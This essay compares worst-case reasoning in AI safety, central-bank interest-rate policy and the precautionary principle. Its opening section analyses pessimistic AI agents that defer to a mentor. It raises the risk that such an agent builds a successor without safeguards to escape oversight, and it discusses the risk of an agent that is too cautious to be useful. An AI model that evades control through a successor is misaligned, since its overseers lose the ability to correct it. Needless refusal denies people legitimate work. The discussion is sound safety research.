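Six years later, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presented an agent that behaves similarly but doesn't use maximin. It maximises ordinary expected value over a vast collection of computable world-models, and gives more credence to those with shorter programs. In this it follows AIXI, Hutter's earlier theoretical model of an ideal reinforcement learner.

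The pessimism comes from the range of rewards. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also gives some credence to world-models in which rewards fall as low as $-L$, for a large $L$ chosen by the designers. After a long run of rewards near 1, the agent has little to gain from a change and much to lose, which is why it is called conservative.

At every step, the agent predicts the value of the best policy available to it. If this is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. To see how easily that can happen, suppose that the agent gives a probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ from now on. Even if it expects the maximum reward otherwise, its predicted value is at most

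$$(1-p)\cdot 1+p\cdot(-L)=1-(L+1)p$$

This is −1 or lower once $p$ reaches $2/(L+1)$. If $L$ is a million, a probability of about two in a million is enough. An expected-utility agent on the islands also needed less credence to change its mind when the disaster was worse. The Golden Handcuffs design deliberately uses this effect.

The agent still needs a reason to find disaster more plausible in new situations than in familiar ones. Ebtekar and Cohen measure novelty by *stopping complexity*, the length of the shortest program that reads through the history and halts at exactly the present moment. If a short program can pick out this moment, then another fairly short program describes a world that behaves normally until now and gives reward $-L$ afterwards. Because the agent favours short programs, it gives that world noticeable credence. A moment in the middle of a long routine is usually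 hard to pick out, so the agent gives the corresponding disaster very little credence. One flaw in the measure is that a step with a round number, such as the millionth, is also easy to describe, so with a large enough $L$ the agent would hand over then even if nothing unusual were happening.

The safety result follows from this. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that decides whether an event $E$ has just occurred. There is a constant $C$, the same for every event, such that if

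$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

then the agent's own policy never causes $E$ until a mentor has done so. Every extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the required $L$. A larger $L$ also means that one precedent is no longer enough. If $L$ is a thousand times the threshold, the formula that Ebtekar and Cohen prove implies that mentors must cause at least the first 36 occurrences of the event before the agent's own policy can cause another.

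To learn what its mentors know, the agent also hands over at random. At step $t$ it does this with probability $t^{-1/3}$, which is one in ten at step 1,000 and one in 100 at step one million, and the mentor stays in charge for periods that slowly lengthen. Ebtekar and Cohen proved a bound on *regret*, the loss from not following the best mentor. For any small positive $\epsilon$, the expected number of steps out of the first $T$ at which the best mentor would have done better by at least $\epsilon$ grows more slowly than

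$$T^{2/3+\epsilon}$$

Ignoring constants and the small $\epsilon$, that is about 10,000 of the first million steps and a million of the first billion. The result covers every mentor the agent has a reasonable chance of selecting.

The new design is simpler than the 2020 agent. It scales the rewards instead of minimising over world-models, and it uses a fixed threshold and a schedule instead of comparing randomly drawn models. It also allows several mentors and gives a rate of learning. Its safety guarantee no longer depends on the agent's initial credence in the true world, and holds with certainty once $L$ is large enough.

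Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledged that no computer can run the agent exactly. Restricting it to events that a computer can recognise quickly, as in 2020, would make it computable but still very slow. They hoped that neural networks could approximate it, and said that experiments would have to show whether any setting of $L$ is both safe and useful. Tests of pessimism in trained systems are separate evidence.

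Another limit is that the agent treats good and bad novelty alike. A large enough $L$ will also prevent the agent from achieving anything that a short program can recognise and that requires better performance than any mentor can manage. Bolder mentors would help only if someone could establish that they were safe. Ebtekar and Cohen also acknowledged the difficulty in the coin example, which is that a mentor must avoid catastrophe even after taking over from another policy.

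The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor could then take control of the original agent and still be unable to stop the new one. The safety result would rule this out if a short enough program could recognise when an agent is building a successor, but "successor" may be hard to define so briefly. An agent could presumably build one in many small steps, none of which looks unusual on its own. Ebtekar and Cohen listed preventing unsafe successors as a problem for future work.

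### Whether too much pessimism fails gracefully

*Safety cases for Pessimism*, an essay by Cohen, describes a way to approximate the idea in trained systems. An adversary tries to learn a world-model that gives the agent as little reward as possible while fitting the observed data almost as well as the best available model. The agent then trains inside this world-model. Allowing the adversary a worse fit makes the agent more pessimistic. If the training data contain many lies and punish every one of them, the adversary can choose a world-model that punishes all lies, including those no human would detect, so the agent learns not to lie.

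Cohen concedes that if the adversary can find a plausible disaster for every action, the agent can't act at all. He suggests several ways to reduce the problem. More training data, or a mentor, can establish that some courses of action are fine. Designers can also make the agent pessimistic only about particular questions, such as whether it is telling a lie, and neutral about the rest. Limiting the adversary to simple world-models would exclude far-fetched ones, such as his example of a world with a God who hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. Cohen argues that if pessimism still hampers the agent too much, that would be "a graceful failure, rather than a catastrophic one".

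This seems right for the 2020 agent and for Golden Handcuffs, provided that a competent mentor is available. But they fail gracefully because of the handover rule, which gives the choice to the mentor. When the agent can find a disaster for every action, every policy has a worst case of zero, and maximin alone ranks them all equally, including the most drastic. Cohen and Hutter's definition allows the agent to break ties arbitrarily, so without the handover rule it might do anything.

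Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had raised a different objection when the 2020 agent appeared. He thought the basic idea was underrated, because an AI system that never did anything drastic in an unfamiliar situation would avoid the worst risks. But he doubted that a method that ignores what people value could both rule out every catastrophe and be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. He credited Cohen with pointing out that if designers set $\beta$ high enough to be confident of safety, the agent might always defer to its mentor and be useless.

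Taken literally, this conflicts with the proof that the probability of handing over goes to zero for any $\beta$ below 1. But that proof sets no deadline, and an agent that defers for longer than anyone is willing to wait is useless in practice. Ebtekar and Cohen's results make it possible to estimate the wait for their own agent. The expected number of times that a low predicted value makes it hand over is at most

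$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count, and $w_\mu$ is the initial credence in the true world. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99 and describing the true world takes 100 bits, which is very few. If $L$ is 1,000, the limit is about 7 million steps, but this protects only against events for which $K(E)+C$ is less than 10 bits. If that sum is 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, $L$ must be about $10^{30}$, and the limit rises to about $10^{34}$ steps. A computer taking a billion steps a second since the beginning of the universe would not have taken that many. These figures are upper limits, and the agent may need its mentor far less often, but neither paper proves that it does.

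## The view that preparing for the worst calls for stronger action

If inflation rises and a central bank does nothing, inflation may keep rising. Economists who have worked out how a bank should prepare for the worst have mostly found that it should respond more strongly, or "more aggressively", than a bank that trusts its model.

A central bank sets a short-term interest rate. When it raises the rate, borrowing costs more, so households and firms spend less and prices rise more slowly. Cutting the rate does the reverse. The bank aims to keep inflation near a target and output near the level the economy can sustain. The difference between actual output and that level is the *output gap*. Shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil, push inflation and output off course, and the bank moves the interest rate to offset them. It relies on a model estimated from past data, which may be wrong about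 how strongly and how quickly the rate affects the economy, or how long inflation would last if the bank did not respond.

Economists often describe a bank's policy by a simple rule:

$$i=g_\pi\,\pi+g_y\,y$$

Here $i$ is the interest rate, $\pi$ is inflation and $y$ is the output gap, all measured as differences from their normal levels. In 1993 the economist John Taylor suggested coefficients of 1.5 on inflation and 0.5 on the output gap, so that a bank raises its rate by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation and by half a point for each extra point of output.

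### Brainard's case for doing less

In 1967 the economist William Brainard showed why a bank that is unsure of its own influence might hold back. Suppose a shock will push spending $e$ points above target, and raising the interest rate by $r$ points lowers spending by $kr$. The bank knows $e$ but not $k$, which has mean $m$ and variance $v$. It wants to minimise the expected square of the miss, $e-kr$, which is

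$$(e-mr)^2+v\,r^2$$

The first term falls to zero if the bank sets $r=e/m$, which offsets the whole shock on average. The second term is the uncertainty that the bank adds by acting, and it grows with the square of the change in the rate. The best compromise is

$$r=\frac{m\,e}{m^2+v}$$

This is less than $e/m$ whenever $v$ is above zero. If the shock is 2 points, $m$ is 1 and $v$ is 0.25, fully offsetting it would take a rise of 2 points, but the best rise is 1.6 points.

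Brainard's bank averages over the possible values of $k$ instead of using maximin, but his example makes inaction unusually safe. If the bank leaves the rate alone, it misses its target by exactly $e$ whatever the value of $k$, so inaction is a constant act.

Giannoni (2002), in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, points out that Brainard's conclusion also requires that the shock and the strength of the interest rate not be too closely correlated. The algebra shows why. If the bank is unsure of the shock too, and expects it to be $\bar e$, the best response is

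$$r=\frac{m\,\bar e+c}{m^2+v}$$

where $c$ is the covariance between $k$ and the shock. This exceeds the full offset, $\bar e/m$, when $c$ is greater than $v\bar e/m$. In that case large shocks tend to come when the interest rate is powerful, so a large change in the rate does the most good when the bank most needs it.

Many economists and central bankers took a rule of thumb from Brainard, which is to work out the best response as if the model were right and then do somewhat less. This might explain why the US Federal Reserve responded so weakly to inflation, a puzzle that Tetlow and von zur Muehlen study in *Robust Monetary Policy with Misspecified Models*. They estimated that between 1980 and 1998 the Fed immediately raised its interest rate by only about 0.3 percentage points for each extra point of inflation. In their model of the US economy, a central bank that cared mainly about inflation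 and trusted the model would have raised it by 4.2 points.

### Rules for the worst case

A maximin bank chooses among rules like Taylor's, and its hypotheses are models of the economy. Its loss usually combines the variability of inflation, the output gap and the interest rate. Economists borrowed the mathematics from *robust control*, a branch of engineering that studies how to keep a system stable when the model of it is only roughly right.

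Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model*, started from two equations that other economists had estimated from US data. In the first, inflation depends on inflation over the past year, and each point of output gap adds 0.14 points to inflation in the next quarter. In the second, the output gap depends on its own past and falls by 0.10 points for each extra point on the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation). If these equations are exactly right, the best simple rule has coefficients of 2.71 on inflation and 1.58 on the output gap.

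Onatski and Stock then combined shocks and model errors into a single disturbance, which could follow any pattern over time within a size limit. When they limited its average square, the worst-case coefficients rose to 6.42 and 2.75. When they instead limited the largest disturbance in any quarter, and assumed that the bank cared about its largest miss, the coefficients were 4.80 and 3.33. Adding errors in the inflation and output data lowered the first pair of coefficients only slightly, unless the errors were very large.

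The pattern of the disturbance matters because an ordinary rule is designed for shocks that are independent from one quarter to the next, so many cancel out. In the worst case, shocks recur at the frequency the economy amplifies most. In Tetlow and von zur Muehlen's model, the ordinary rule left the bank most exposed to disturbances that recur about every four years. The worst-case rules spread the losses more evenly over fast and slow disturbances. But if the model was right and the shocks were ordinary, they raised the total loss from 3.8 under the ordinary rule to as much as 5.0.

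They also report that the economist Thomas Sargent found the same tendency in 1999 in a model of an open economy with a similarly unrestricted set of shocks. The more weight he gave to bad outcomes, the more aggressive the best rule became.

Giannoni considered a much smaller set. In his model, people look ahead when they decide how much to spend and what prices to set. The bank is unsure only of how strongly spending reacts to the real interest rate and how strongly inflation reacts to the output gap. He let each parameter vary over its 95 per cent confidence interval. In the worst case, spending reacts about 70 per cent more strongly than the central estimate implies, and inflation about 30 per cent more strongly. With the output coefficient in the bank's interest-rate rule fixed at 0.5, the coefficient on inflation rises from 2.217 to 8.294.

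| Study and set | Inflation response, model trusted | Inflation response, worst case | Output response, model trusted | Output response, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onatski and Stock, limit on average square | 2.71 | 6.42 | 1.58 | 2.75 |
| Onatski and Stock, limit in each quarter | 2.71 | 4.80 | 1.58 | 3.33 |
| Giannoni, two uncertain parameters | 2.22 | 8.29 | 0.5 (fixed) | 0.5 (fixed) |
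| Tetlow and von zur Muehlen, bank cares mainly about inflation | 4.24 | 16.6 | 1.81 | 8.5 |
| Tetlow and von zur Muehlen, bank cares mainly about output | 1.89 | 2.10 | 3.51 | 2.35 |

The figures for Tetlow and von zur Muehlen are immediate responses, under rules that also depend on the previous quarter's interest rate. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen limited the average square of the disturbance in both cases. Even with the same model and set, the result depends on what the bank values. A bank that cares mainly about output responds a little more to inflation when it prepares for the worst case, but noticeably less to output.

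In Giannoni's figures, the maximin rule's stronger response cuts the bank's loss from 3.30 to 3.02 if the worst case is true, but raises it from 2.28 to 2.46 if the central estimates are right. A bank that averaged over just these two hypotheses would prefer the maximin rule to the ordinary one only if it gave the worst case a probability of more than about 40 per cent. That is a high probability for a hypothesis that puts both parameters at the edge of their confidence intervals.

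### Why too weak a response can be the danger

In Onatski and Stock's basic equations, inflation doesn't fade by itself. If it rises by a point and the bank leaves the interest rate unchanged, the real interest rate falls by a point, so spending increases and inflation rises further. To stop this, the bank must raise its rate by more than a point for each extra point of inflation. Inaction is therefore not the constant act it was in Brainard's example. If the bank does nothing, inflation gets out of control even when the model is exactly right, and possible errors in the model can make this worse.

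Onatski and Stock explain their stronger rules in a similar way. A particularly bad case for the bank is an economy that is unstable on its own and hardly responds to interest rates. Only a forceful rule can then control inflation. If the economy responds normally to interest rates, the same rule makes it more volatile than necessary, but that loss is smaller than the one the rule prevents in the bad case.

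An invented example separates the effect of maximin from the effect of what the bank doesn't know. Let $x$ be the distance of inflation from its target. Next quarter it will be $\rho x-kr$ plus a random shock, where $\rho$ is the persistence of inflation and $k$ is the strength of the interest rate. The bank moves its rate by $r=gx$, and it dislikes variability in inflation and in the interest rate equally. If $\rho-kg$ lies between −1 and 1, its average loss is proportional to

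$$\frac{1+g^2}{1-(\rho-kg)^2}$$

Outside that range, inflation moves further and further from target. With $\rho=0.9$ and $k=1$, the best response is $g=0.54$. The table shows how the best response changes if either $\rho$ or $k$ is uncertain. The averaging bank gives each possible value a credence of one half.

| What the bank doesn't know | Best $g$ on average | Best $g$ in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
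| Nothing | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Whether the strength of the rate, $k$, is 0.4 or 1.6 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Whether the persistence of inflation, $\rho$, is 0.7 or 1.1 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

If the strength of the interest rate's effect is uncertain, the averaging bank does slightly less, as Brainard's did, while the maximin bank does more because its worst case is that the effect is weak and inflation lasts too long. If persistence is uncertain, both banks do more. At a persistence of 1.1, the gap between inflation and its target grows by a tenth every quarter unless the bank responds, causing losses large enough to affect the average as well as the worst case.

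Economists have found the same effect in fuller models without using maximin. Giannoni (2006), in *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty*, reports that Ulf Söderström showed in 2002 that an averaging bank responds more aggressively when it is uncertain about the persistence of inflation. Most other studies that averaged over uncertain parameters had supported Brainard. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen credit Roger Craine's 1979 work and earlier work by Gregory Chow with showing more generally that uncertainty can call for stronger action. Some kinds of uncertainty can therefore produce a stronger response without maximin, although maximin strengthens it further in the invented example.

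The bank's response also depends on how much it dislikes moving the interest rate. In the example, a response of 0.9 would cancel the expected persistence completely, but because of this dislike, a bank that is sure of both numbers chooses 0.54. It therefore lets part of each shock through, which leaves it more exposed to the hypotheses on which shocks last or the rate has a weak effect. Without this dislike, the maximin bank would choose 0.9 in every row of the table, the same as a bank that trusted its model.

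The bank's dislike of moving the interest rate also explains why it responds more strongly in Giannoni's 2002 model, even though the rate is more powerful in that model's worst case. Spending is then more sensitive both to shocks and to the bank's efforts to offset them. Because the bank normally offsets only part of a shock, the added sensitivity to shocks has the larger effect, and the bank has to move its rate further to contain the damage. Giannoni describes this bank as even more cautious than Brainard's because it cares so much about doing badly. Its caution leads it to respond more because it is guarding against unstable inflation, whereas Brainard's bank guards against the unpredictable effects of its own actions.

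### When the worst case calls for a weaker response

The largest coefficients came from sets that combined shocks and model errors into a single disturbance. Onatski and Stock doubted that these sets were right for studying model uncertainty, because shocks alone can produce the worst case. They preferred a set in which every coefficient in the equations might be wrong, by an amount that could change over time. The resulting rule has coefficients of 3.2 on inflation and 2.3 on the output gap, only moderately higher than the 2.71 and 1.58 for a bank that trusts its model.

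When they restricted the errors further, so that the equations might be wrong but did not change over time, the response to output stayed about the same as for a bank without model uncertainty. The response to inflation fell towards one, the minimum that keeps the basic model stable.

Tetlow and von zur Muehlen found a larger change. When they considered errors in specific parts of their model instead of a general disturbance, the long-run response to an extra point of inflation fell to between 1.1 and 3.2 points. A bank that trusted the model and cared mainly about output would have raised its rate by 6.6 points in the long run. If the bank feared only a one-time change in the persistence of output, its rule came close to the one they had estimated for the Federal Reserve, with an immediate response to inflation of 0.16, compared with the estimated 0.32. They concluded that "the denser the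 fog of Knightian uncertainty, the greater the tendency for decisive action". (Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty to which nobody can attach probabilities.)

That conclusion needs a qualification, because the goal changed along with the hypothesis set. In most of the restricted cases, the economists couldn't compute the rule with the lowest worst-case loss, so they looked for the rule that would keep the economy stable under the largest possible errors. Such a rule can allow wide swings in inflation, as long as the swings don't keep growing. The response may therefore be weaker partly because the economists required only stability. If the model was right, the rule that resembled the Federal Reserve's produced a loss of 10.8, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary rule.

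Even with a single goal, adding one hypothesis can turn a stronger response into a weaker one. The bank in the invented example that doesn't know whether $k$ is 0.4 or 1.6 responds with 0.63. If it added a third hypothesis, that $k$ is 4, the response with the best worst case would drop to 0.41, below the 0.54 that the bank would choose if it knew that $k$ was 1. With $k$ at 4, a response of 0.63 would overshoot, turning an excess of 1 point of inflation into a shortfall of 1.6 points in the next quarter and an excess of 2.6 points in the quarter after that, without any new shock. No hypothesis in the set makes a weak response as harmful, since persistence is 0.9 and inflation eventually fades by itself.

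The bank may also have no reason to change its response, as Onatski and Stock showed in a simplified theoretical model. In that model, the only uncertainty is how strongly the output gap affects inflation, and there is no penalty for moving the interest rate. They proved that every rule that is best without model uncertainty already keeps the economy stable under the largest errors that any rule can withstand. Once the error is large enough to remove the effect of output on inflation, the bank has no way to control inflation.

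In Giannoni's later model, narrowing the set reverses the result. The bank follows a more flexible rule that also uses past interest rates and the change in the output gap. It is unsure of several parameters, including how long shocks last, and the worst case has the most persistent shocks the set allows. The worst-case coefficient on inflation is 1.424, compared with 0.641 for a bank that knows the parameters. But the rule doesn't depend directly on the persistence of shocks. The coefficient rises because spending and inflation are again most sensitive in the worst case.

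That worst case depends on the possibility that many supply shocks are inefficient, for example because firms want higher profit margins. Efficient supply shocks change the amount the economy ought to produce. If the bank can be sure that inefficient shocks play at most a small role, the worst case becomes one in which spending is *less* sensitive to interest rates. The maximin bank then responds less strongly than a bank that knows the parameters, with a coefficient on inflation of about 0.59, according to Giannoni's formula.

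In Giannoni's main calculation, the stronger rule reduced the worst-case loss by only 1.3 per cent, although it more than doubled the coefficient on inflation and raised the other coefficients by smaller amounts. With inefficient supply shocks but the other parameters at their central estimates, it raised the loss by 2.3 per cent. Its advantage was much larger when he widened the parameter ranges, letting spending be up to three times as sensitive as the central estimate and inflation up to 21 times. The case for strong action in his model therefore depends largely on whether a bank should take such extreme values seriously.

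## The view that worst-case reasoning favours neither caution nor force

Maximin can favour a weaker or a stronger policy response, depending on whether the worst errors in the set of models come from doing too much or too little. In *Policymaking under uncertainty* (2009), the economist Gadi Barlevy applied it to the setting where Brainard had found a reason to do less, and it could produce a weaker response or none at all. In other settings it produced a stronger one. Early studies of worst-case interest-rate rules had mostly produced forceful ones, and Barlevy argued that some readers were wrong to conclude from this that worst-case reasoning itself calls for force.

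Philosophers reached a similar conclusion separately while debating the precautionary principle. If acting and not acting might both lead to disaster, a rule against risking disaster favours neither.

### Doing too much and doing too little

Brainard's bank raised the interest rate by $r$ points to offset a shock of $x$ points, knowing the mean and variance of $k$, the strength of its instrument. Barlevy's bank knows only that $k$ lies between a lowest value $k_L$ and a highest value $k_H$. It chooses $r$ to make the largest possible squared miss as small as it can. If $k_L$ is above zero, the answer is

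$$r=\frac{x}{(k_L+k_H)/2}$$

so the bank acts as if the strength were at the midpoint of the range. For any given $r$, the largest miss occurs at one end of the range. If the instrument is weak, the bank does too little, and if it is strong, the bank overshoots. Whenever one of these misses is larger than the other, the bank can reduce it by changing $r$, so the best response makes them equal.

The following figures are illustrative. The shock is 10 points, and the bank starts with strengths from 1 to 3. Each other row extends that range with one new extreme value.

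| Possible strengths | Worst-case response | Largest miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 to 3 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| −0.1 to 3 | 0 | 10 |

A bank that knew the strength was 2 would also respond with 5, so a range that extends equally far on both sides of 2 does not change the response. Including 0.5 as a possible strength makes the bank do more, because its instrument may be very weak, while including 5 makes it do less, because the instrument may be very strong.

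Barlevy describes the maximin response as a more extreme form of Brainard's caution. That is true when the strength might be negative, but not when it lies between 1 and 3. A bank that gave strengths of 1 and 3 a probability of one half each would respond with 4 under Brainard's formula, while the maximin bank responds with 5.

Maximin favours one direction only if the range is lopsided, and Barlevy asks where such a range would come from. A bank usually estimates the strength from past data and rules out values that fit badly. If the random errors in the data are symmetric, values that are too high should be as hard to rule out as values that are too low, so the bank would respond as if it knew the strength. He adds that it is somewhat arbitrary to treat one value as possible and an almost identical one as impossible.

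### When the instrument might backfire

A strength of −0.1 means that raising the rate increases spending slightly instead of reducing it, so any rise leaves a miss of more than 10 points. A cut does the same if the strength is positive. Inaction is still a constant act, with a miss of exactly 10 points whatever the strength, and here it has the best worst case. Choosing the response at random wouldn't help. Because the loss grows with the square of the miss, a random choice never does better than the average response, under any strength.

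In *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (2010), Barlevy explains the result by imagining an opponent who sets the strength of the bank's instrument after seeing the bank's decision. If the range of possible strengths includes zero, the opponent can make the instrument ineffective, so the bank can't guarantee anything better than inaction. If the range also includes negative values, the opponent can make any intervention have the opposite of its intended effect.

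The bank's response changes abruptly when the lowest possible strength falls below zero. If the possible strengths run from 0.01 to 3, the bank raises its rate by 6.6 points, and its largest possible miss is 9.93 points. If they run from −0.01 to 3, it does nothing, and its largest possible miss is 10 points. If the true strength is 1.5, the first bank almost hits its target and the second misses by 10 points. Barlevy thought that giving up so much elsewhere for a tiny gain in the worst case had "a certain tail-wagging-the-dog aspect". A bank that averages over the possible strengths hardly reacts to the possibility of a negative one. If it gave a 1 per cent credence to a strength of −0.1 and split the rest equally between 1 and 3, it would raise its rate by 3.998 points instead of 4.

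Intervention can also be riskier than inaction when its direct effects are well understood. Barlevy cites an example by Narayana Kocherlakota and Christopher Phelan in which intervening can't improve the best outcome but makes a worse equilibrium possible, so a maximin policymaker does nothing.

### Lasting shocks and conflicting targets

Barlevy then built two simple models to show why other settings can favour stronger action. In one, based on work by Thomas Sargent, the bank knows the strength of its instrument but not how long shocks last. Each quarter's disturbance is $\rho$ times the previous quarter's, plus a new random shock. The bank has to act before it sees the new disturbance, so it offsets a fixed share $a$ of the previous one. Apart from a part that the bank can't affect, its average loss is proportional to

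$$\frac{(\rho-a)^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

The numerator is the squared error in the bank's response. The denominator makes the same error more harmful when $\rho$ is high, because lasting disturbances build up. Barlevy proved that if the range of $\rho$ is centred on a positive value, the worst-case response is above the midpoint. For example, if $\rho$ ranges from 0.3 to 0.9, the midpoint is 0.6 and the worst-case response is about 0.71.

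Barlevy points out that an averaging bank also goes above the midpoint, so the stronger response doesn't come from maximin. In this example, an averaging bank that gives equal credence to 0.3 and 0.9 goes further than the maximin bank, offsetting about 0.80 of the previous disturbance. Maximin makes the response to uncertain persistence milder here, but it strengthened the response of the bank that had to stop inflation from feeding on itself.

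The other model, which simplifies Giannoni's, has two targets. Inflation is $\pi=\lambda y+x$, where $y$ is the output gap and $x$ is a shock. The bank can reduce inflation only by pushing output below normal, and the smaller $\lambda$ is, the more output it loses for each point of reduction. It must choose how much inflation to accept before it knows $\lambda$.

Suppose the shock is 10 points and the bank dislikes squared misses in inflation and output equally. If it knows that $\lambda$ is 1, it accepts 5 points of inflation and 5 points of lost output. If $\lambda$ might be as low as 0.5, holding inflation to 5 points could reduce output by 10 points. A maximin bank therefore accepts 8 points of inflation and loses at most 4 points of output. Adding higher values of $\lambda$ doesn't change its choice, because the worst case is always the lowest value.

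This bank protects output more forcefully and fights inflation less forcefully, so whether its policy is aggressive or cautious depends on the target. The model also doesn't fully explain Giannoni's stronger rule, because in his worst case inflation reacted more strongly to the output gap than expected, which corresponds to a high $\lambda$ rather than a low one.

### A set of models for any policy

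Barlevy contrasts these problems with a puzzle that the mathematician Richard Bellman posed in 1956. A hiker walks a mile straight into a forest from a long, straight road, takes a nap and forgets which way the road is. The search path with the shortest worst case always reaches the road within about 6.4 miles. The puzzle's terms determine the hypothesis set, because the road must be a mile away in some direction. Economists, however, have to choose which models to include, and their choice often changes the policy.

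Onatski and Williams (2002) went further in *Modeling Model Uncertainty*, remarking that for any policy rule, one can design a set of models against which that rule is best. They cited a result in control theory for the precise argument, but a simple example shows the idea.

Suppose the bank faces a shock of 10 points and strengths from 1 to 3, and someone wants it to raise its rate by exactly 7 points. Adding more possible strengths won't achieve this, because positive values below 1 can bring the response close to 6.7 but no higher, and a negative value makes it zero. They could instead add a hypothesis in which currency traders will attack unless the rise is exactly 7 points, and an attack causes a miss of 100 points. The largest miss from a rise of 7 is 11 points, when the strength is 3. Every other response now has a largest miss of at least 100, so the bank chooses 7.

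Someone could justify inaction in the same way, by supposing that traders attack if the bank changes its rate at all. Adding a hypothesis makes an option best if every alternative does worse under that hypothesis than the option does in its worst case across all hypotheses, including the new one. This is the condition for a reversal, applied to every alternative. No hypothesis can do this for an option whose worst case is already the lowest possible reward, such as an unprecedented action for Cohen and Hutter's agent.

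The currency example is contrived, but Onatski and Williams found a reversal with sets estimated from data. They used the same small model of the US economy as Onatski and Stock, and estimated how wrong it might be. Almost all the resulting worst-case rules were more aggressive than the ordinary rule for a bank that trusted the model. The most damaging errors involved very slow movements in the economy, which Onatski and Williams thought such a simple model was not meant to describe. When they considered only fluctuations lasting 6 to 32 quarters, almost all the worst-case rules were less aggressive than the ordinary rule.

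They had to scale down the estimated errors to obtain some of these rules, because at full size no simple rule could guarantee a finite loss. With all the sources of error combined and scaled down, one of their methods gave coefficients of 1.4 on inflation and 0.7 on the output gap, close to Taylor's 1.5 and 0.5. They kept the same model and decision rule throughout, and narrowed the set based on their judgement of what the model could describe.

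Onatski and Williams also showed that preparing for one set can leave a bank exposed to another. They computed a rule that would withstand the largest possible disturbances, with coefficients of 3.10 and 1.41. When they then allowed for errors in the model's own coefficients, the rule made the economy unstable under errors within a 20 per cent confidence region. Taylor's milder rule kept the economy stable throughout a 60 per cent region. A mistake about how strongly the interest rate affects the economy matters more when the bank moves the rate further, and a set that limits disturbances to the same size under every rule omits this effect.

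### Catastrophe on both sides

According to the philosopher Neil Manson (2002), the many versions of the precautionary principle all have three parts, which Turner and Hartzell describe in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004). The *damage condition* specifies the harm an activity might cause. The *knowledge condition* specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm. The *remedy* specifies what they should do, which could range from paying for research into alternatives to banning the activity.

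Manson considered a version he called the *catastrophe principle*. Under it, people should apply the remedy whenever an activity might, for all anyone knows, cause a catastrophe.

The objection to this principle resembles the *many-gods objection* to Pascal's wager. The wager is an argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering, however unlikely that is. The many-gods objection is that belief might lead to eternal suffering too, because there might instead be a god who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe out of fear. Manson argued that any precaution might likewise cause a catastrophe in the long run, so the mere possibility of catastrophe can't be a sufficient reason to take a precaution.

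A maximin agent would have the same difficulty if its hypothesis set contained everything it couldn't rule out. Like Cohen and Hutter's agent without its handover rule, it could find a disaster for every option and would have no reason to prefer any of them. In Barlevy's models, by contrast, maximin nearly always recommends a particular response, though which one differs between hypothesis sets.

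Giving more weight to pessimistic predictions doesn't remove the difficulty. Turner and Hartzell quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who proposed in 1984 that people give "the prophecy of doom" greater heed than the prophecy of bliss. His rule helps when one expert predicts disaster and another predicts success, but not when one predicts disaster from using a technology and the other predicts disaster from doing without it.

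### Whether precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that this happens constantly in real policy. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he criticised a strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argued that this version forbids every course of action, including inaction, because every option carries risks.

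Regulation can deny people benefits, as when long testing protects patients from unsafe drugs but also keeps effective ones from them. It can also replace one danger with another. A country that bans nuclear power, for example, may burn more coal and add to global warming. Regulation also costs money, and poorer people tend to be less healthy.

Sunstein's example of arsenic in American drinking water involves several of these risks. In the worst case, keeping the existing limit might lead to over 100 deaths a year. A stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. By some disputed estimates, spending that much could itself lead to as many as 30 deaths, because it would make people poorer. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried that higher water bills would lead people to use private wells, which contain high levels of arsenic.

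The strong principle rules out both limits, because either might cause deaths. A maximin agent compares the numbers of deaths and chooses one of the limits. The table simplifies Sunstein's figures, and the figure of 120 deaths from private wells is invented.

| Hypothesis | Deaths a year, existing limit | Deaths a year, stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Low levels of arsenic are very dangerous | 100 | 0 |
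| Arsenic does little harm, but the cost of regulation does more | 6 | 30 |
| Arsenic is very dangerous, and people switch to private wells | 100 | 120 |

If a maximin regulator considers only the first two hypotheses, the worst case is 100 deaths under the existing limit and 30 under the stricter one, so the regulator tightens the limit. Adding the hypothesis about wells raises the worst case for the stricter limit to 120, so the regulator keeps the existing limit. Sunstein's charge of paralysis therefore doesn't apply to maximin unless the worst cases are equal. Like the strong principle, though, maximin doesn't consistently favour regulation.

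Sunstein also explained why the principle so often seems to give clear advice. People mind losses from a change more than benefits they never receive, tend to think of nature as harmless, and notice dangers that come easily to mind, so they see only some of the risks. In maximin terms, their set contains hypotheses in which action causes catastrophe, but few or none in which inaction does. Maximin would look conservative over such a set too, which may partly explain why people readily associate it with leaving things alone.

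Defenders of the principle reply that Sunstein attacked a version that few people hold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Randall argues that the charge of paralysis depends on assuming that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. But most versions refer to severe dangers, and historical case studies suggest that regulating and not regulating typically cause unequal harm.

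Requiring a threat to be credible seems to answer Manson's objection, because a merely conceivable catastrophe no longer triggers the principle. It works less well against Sunstein, who already required some scientific plausibility, although he set the threshold very low. Burning more coal, delaying medicines and switching to contaminated wells are all credible dangers. To choose between them, defenders have to compare the harms on each side. Sunstein thought this sensible, but a substantial change to the principle.

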